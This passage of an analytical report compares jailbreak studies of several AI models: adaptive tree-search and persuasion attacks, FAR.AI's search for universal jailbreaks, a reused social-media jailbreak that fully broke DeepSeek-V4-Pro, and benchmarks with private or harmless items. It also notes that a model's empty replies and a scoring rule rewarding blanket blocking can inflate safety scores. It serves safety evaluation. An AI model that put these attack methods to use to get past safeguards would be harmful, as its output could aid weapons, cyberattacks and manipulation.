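The bottom row is the only one Franco uses for overall comparisons, because all three models faced the same requests under both attacks. But the row averages the two attacks, and a real attacker can try both. Against Fable 5, tree search succeeded on 393 requests and persuasion on 33, so at least one attack succeeded on between 393 and 426 requests, or 5.0% to 5.4% of the list. That is about twice the 2.72% average. The same calculation gives 8.5% to 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 8.8% to 16.4% for Fable 5.1.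 Fable 5 still has the lowest rate, but the other two ranges overlap, so the order of those two models is uncertain.

The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges have to agree. If one vote out of five is enough, Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1 (10.39% against 9.91%). If all five have to agree, Fable 5.1's rate is three times as high as Opus 4.8's (4.11% against 1.37%). Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. All the rates could be too low, because harmful replies that the first scorer missed never reach the panel, and nobody has checked a large sample by hand.

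The models also failed on different requests. Under the two shared attacks, 21.9% of attempts to get help with exploit development succeeded on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Fable 5 did worse than the other two models on misinformation, where 21.7% succeeded.

### Refusal rate and robustness

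Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the attempts in the shared tests, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8 and 24% for Fable 5.1. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco also calculated success rates using only the attempts that each model answered:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts answered | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
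| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

When only answered attempts are counted, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 under tree search shrinks from 3.5 percentage points to 0.4. Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better under tree search mostly because it replied less often. The gaps remain under persuasion, where Fable 5.1's rate among answered attempts is about 14 times Fable 5's.

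The rate over all attempts is the right measure of how often an attacker gets harmful material, since an attacker who receives nothing has failed. The rate over answered attempts is more useful for predicting what might happen if Anthropic made Fable 5 reply more often. It is still only a rough guide, because each model's rate covers a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 gave empty replies mainly to the prompts most likely to succeed, 9.7% would be too low. A better comparison would use only requests that all three models answered. An empty reply can also come from a separate filter or a technical fault, in which case it would be weak evidence about the model itself.

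Franco sent no harmless requests, so the study can't show what Fable 5's silence costs ordinary users.

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using a newer attacker model (Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B) and a different model to score prompts during tree search. These changes don't affect the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but a better attacker could explain part of the apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

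Franco doubts that the newer attacker model explains the whole decline, because a better attacker should help about equally in every attack family and should not make any category safer. Yet success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. The first argument is weak because the persuasion attack gets one try and no feedback, so its success may depend heavily on how well the attacker writes, while tree search can recover from a poor first draft. Changing the attacker can also make a large difference by itself, as it did in Google's tests of Gemini 4 Argon. Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, since an 18-fold increase is a lot to attribute to the attacker, but the size of the decline is uncertain. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would settle this, but Franco has not done it.

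### The cost of a reusable jailbreak

Timm and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning fixed attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. These are more useful to an attacker than a prompt that works once, because a harmful project usually involves many questions.

The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They left out every method that adapts to the target's replies. Each attack went through three stages, separately for each model and domain:

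1. Try the attack on 8 requests, and continue if it succeeds on at least 4.
2. Try it on 24 other requests, and continue if it succeeds on at least half.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the domain. It counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 75%.

GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and a success had to pass all three checks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
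|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These results date from July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the team tested two weeks before the newest models, also had no universal jailbreaks.

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large for details of the method to explain, but the dollar figures need careful reading. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks, but a more careful estimate in the report, which includes the cost of confirming that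 an attack is reliable and discounts near-duplicates, is $206. All these figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical limit. When none of 1,000 random attacks works, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all such attacks would work. Timm and colleagues calculate that a search would cost $14,000 if the true share were at that limit. Grok 4.5 has the same limit in biology as Fable 5 has in every domain, so the number mostly reflects how much testing the team did. Many attacks could also remain undiscovered, because the 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, and 3 in 1,000 of those would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

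The automated scoring probably made the 75% threshold stricter in practice. In a check against 600 human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. The miss rate must have varied between attacks, however. The scoring missed a third of successes in biology, which would cap every score there at 67% if the misses were spread evenly, but ten expert attacks on the older Grok 4.3 passed the threshold. Even so, some attacks close to the threshold probably went uncounted. The human labels came from older models, so they don't directly show how well the scoring worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

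FAR.AI has no product to sell in these results, but it wants others to adopt its approach. It published the leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards and suggests that governments could require this standard when they buy AI systems.

### Why "held" and "2.72%" can both be true

Fable 5 "held" in the sense that no attack succeeded on 75% of the requests in any domain. Many attacks could each succeed on a few requests without changing that result. For example, if a tester has 100 requests and 20 attacks, and each attack succeeds on a different five requests, the attacks together succeed on all 100. The average success rate is still only 5%, and no attack is close to universal. Almost all of them would fail the first stage of FAR.AI's test.

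A low average success rate can hide one highly effective attack. If one of 1,500 attacks works on 80% of requests and the rest never work, the average success rate is about 0.05%. That looks excellent, but anyone who finds the one that works can use it repeatedly.

The two studies also used different attacks and covered different harms. Most of Franco's successes against Fable 5 came from an attacker that rewrote its prompt for each request after seeing the replies, a method FAR.AI's test excluded. The studies nearly agree on fixed attacks, since Franco's static disguises succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.04% of the time. The clearest overlap in harms is cybersecurity, where attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.28% of the time in Franco's study. FAR.AI's test did not cover misinformation, where Fable 5 did worst in Franco's study.

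FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks on either Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. In the AI4I study, however, 9.24% of cybersecurity attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, about 33 times the rate for Fable 5. FAR.AI's pass-or-fail test can separate a badly protected model from a well protected one, but it can't rank models that have no universal jailbreaks.

### What a fixed attack can establish

A static test is most informative when the attack works. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked 100% of the plainly worded requests. The researchers then tried a jailbreak shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and left its wording unchanged. It succeeded 100% of the time and took about 15 minutes of work.

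The team also tried two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes. Both succeeded 99.6% of the time, so the extra effort didn't help. These results are enough to refute any claim that the model's safeguards are robust, even without an adaptive attacker. DeepSeek could have found the problem before release by testing the new model with a known attack on its previous one, but it can't fix copies people have already downloaded. Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft harmful requests for the leaderboard.

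A static suite without the right attack can miss a weakness like this. The cloud company Ubicloud compared models on older public benchmarks, including the PAIR and GCG attacks from JailbreakBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5 out of 100 for jailbreak resistance, and Opus 4.8 scored 100. Yet the old public jailbreak always worked on the DeepSeek model, and PAIR succeeded in 7.66% of Franco's attempts on Opus 4.8.

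### Private test items

Developers can train their models on public attacks, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. The table gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against each of three models released in November.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
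|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attack counts here if it succeeds once, while FAR.AI's test counts only universal jailbreaks. These rates therefore don't mean that OpenAI's safeguards have weakened since GPT-5.6 Sol withstood that test in July.

Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions, where participants adapt to the models they face. In the November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. When a benchmark reuses these attacks on later models, however, they are static and no longer adapt to the model being tested.

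Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the requests are harmful and whether the scoring is accurate. This matters more when the tester has a commercial interest. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading models. On 2 December, Gray Swan added prompt injection results for a model listed as "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Cygnet is also the name of a defence that human attackers broke in 2024. Gray Swan therefore appears to be scoring its own product on a test that only it can inspect. The results may be accurate, but an outside auditor with access to the test items could confirm them without making the items public.

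### Counting harmless requests

The Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis also launched on 1 December 2026, includes harmless requests, which the AI4I study lacked. It combines four public tests with one that the company developed to check whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. A model's score is the average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals.

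As with the jailbreak defences, a different weight could change the ranking, so both shares are worth checking separately.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where a developer can add filters. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. The local setup is realistic, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But because of this difference, a gap between a closed and an open model may come from the filters rather than the models' training.

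The index covers the harms that industry partners identified as most concerning. NVIDIA and Microsoft helped develop the accompanying list of risks, and other supporters include Gray Swan, the security company CrowdStrike and Scale. Several of these companies make models or sell security products, so they have a stake in which harms the index covers. Artificial Analysis chose harms that almost everyone condemns. This leaves less room for bias in deciding what counts as harmful, but it also excludes the manipulation requests on which Fable 5.1 did worst.

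How a test scores blocked prompts could matter just as much. One of the five component tests is a version of FORTRESS, which has its own leaderboard at Scale Labs. On that leaderboard, a harmful prompt blocked by a provider's filter gets a harm score of zero, but a blocked harmless prompt doesn't count as a refusal. A filter that blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect score for both safety and usefulness. Artificial Analysis may count blocked prompts differently in its version. The scoring rule could greatly affect the rank of a model like Fable 5, which returned nothing to 44% of Franco's attempts.
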